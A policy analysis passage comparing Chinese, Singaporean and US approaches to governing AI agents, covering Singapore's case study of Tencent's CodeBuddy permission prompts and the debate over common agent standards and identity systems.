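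Singapore's advice on OpenClaw resembles China's even more. Both governments recommend keeping it off a person's main computer, limiting its access and requiring approval for important actions. China published its advice about two months earlier, but Singapore's IMDA says its own drew on tests by the country's agencies and the experience of companies such as Grab and Microsoft. Both governments were responding to the same permissive software, which explains the resemblance without any copying.

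### Tencent as a model case

The best evidence of Chinese influence in Singapore's framework is a case study of Tencent's CodeBuddy, which IMDA presents as an example of meaningful human oversight. The agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. It also prompts the user before running shell commands or contacting outside addresses. Users must confirm that they trust a new MCP server before the agent connects to it.

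CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, it tells the user that a command will back up a database, ask for a password and leave the original unchanged. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again even if the user has already approved that type of command. This limits the damage from a saved approval that is too broad.

Singapore's government has therefore recommended a Chinese product's safeguards to other organisations, which is stronger evidence of influence than a seat on a committee. The footnotes also list Alibaba Cloud's agent identity service next to Microsoft's, and Alipay's payment protocol next to those of OpenAI and Google. Singapore evidently treats Chinese companies as a normal source of good practice.

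The case study doesn't show that Tencent changed Singapore's advice. IMDA already had a framework and was looking for examples to illustrate it, and it also used cases from Google, PwC and several local companies. CodeBuddy's allow, ask and deny rules are also much like Claude Code's. If a Singaporean bank copied them from the case study, a Chinese company would be passing on a design that was already common in the US.

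The Singapore government's choice of tools also limits the role of Chinese software. Its technology agency introduced the US coding agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026, so the permission prompts officials see in their daily work come largely from US products.

### Common standards or separate ecosystems?

People who expect common standards point to the problems of working without them. At the Vienna meeting, the engineers from Nokia, China Mobile and Huawei argued that agents and services would fragment unless companies worked on shared protocols. Suhas Nandakumar, another participant, described dozens of frameworks that each communicate differently, and security gaps caused by login keys that any program running on a machine can access. Without a shared protocol, each pair of systems needs its own connecting code, which somebody has to secure.

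*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, finds less direct duplication between the two bodies than the number of groups suggests. For example, one IETF group works on how publishers state their preferences about AI's use of their content, and another works on how automated visitors prove their identity to websites. These separate efforts can fit together, though Flanagan is discussing the division of technical work, not rivalry between countries.

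Others expect the market to settle the matter. In Vienna, Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A would rebuild them on a new IETF protocol when both already handle sessions and context on a large scale. Under a January version of the proposed charter, quoted by Raggett (2026), the group was already expected to use existing protocols such as A2A as a baseline. If this view is right, common standards will come mostly from US designs that Chinese companies help maintain.

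The newsletter Geopolitechs warns that China and the United States could build incompatible agent ecosystems, splitting the internet further. Even then, it expects some basic agreement on logging, permissions and risk controls. The Chinese government's stated aim of compatibility with domestic chips and operating systems gives some support to the warning, as do US proposals to keep Chinese models out of federal work.

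*China's Answer to AI Safety* (Ofonagoro, 2026) contrasts China's policy focus on controlling what agents may do with the US debate over slowing the development of the most capable models. The contrast is weaker for products, since US companies also build sandboxes and permission systems. A government can also slow development and require controls at the same time.

The most likely result is agreement on many safeguards but disagreement over who administers them. Developers everywhere have practical reasons to limit agents' access, keep logs and have agents ask before taking irreversible actions. Agent identity is much more political, because the organisation that issues an agent's credentials can also withdraw them. China may well require its own identity code at home while Chinese companies continue to use MCP and support foreign identity systems abroad.

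Software can support both identity systems, so an agent could present a Chinese code in Shanghai and a web-based identity in Lisbon. But supporting both adds code that can fail, and the two systems may interpret the same permission differently. Large companies can afford to test for these problems, while a volunteer who maintains a small framework would more likely support one system and leave users of the other without help.
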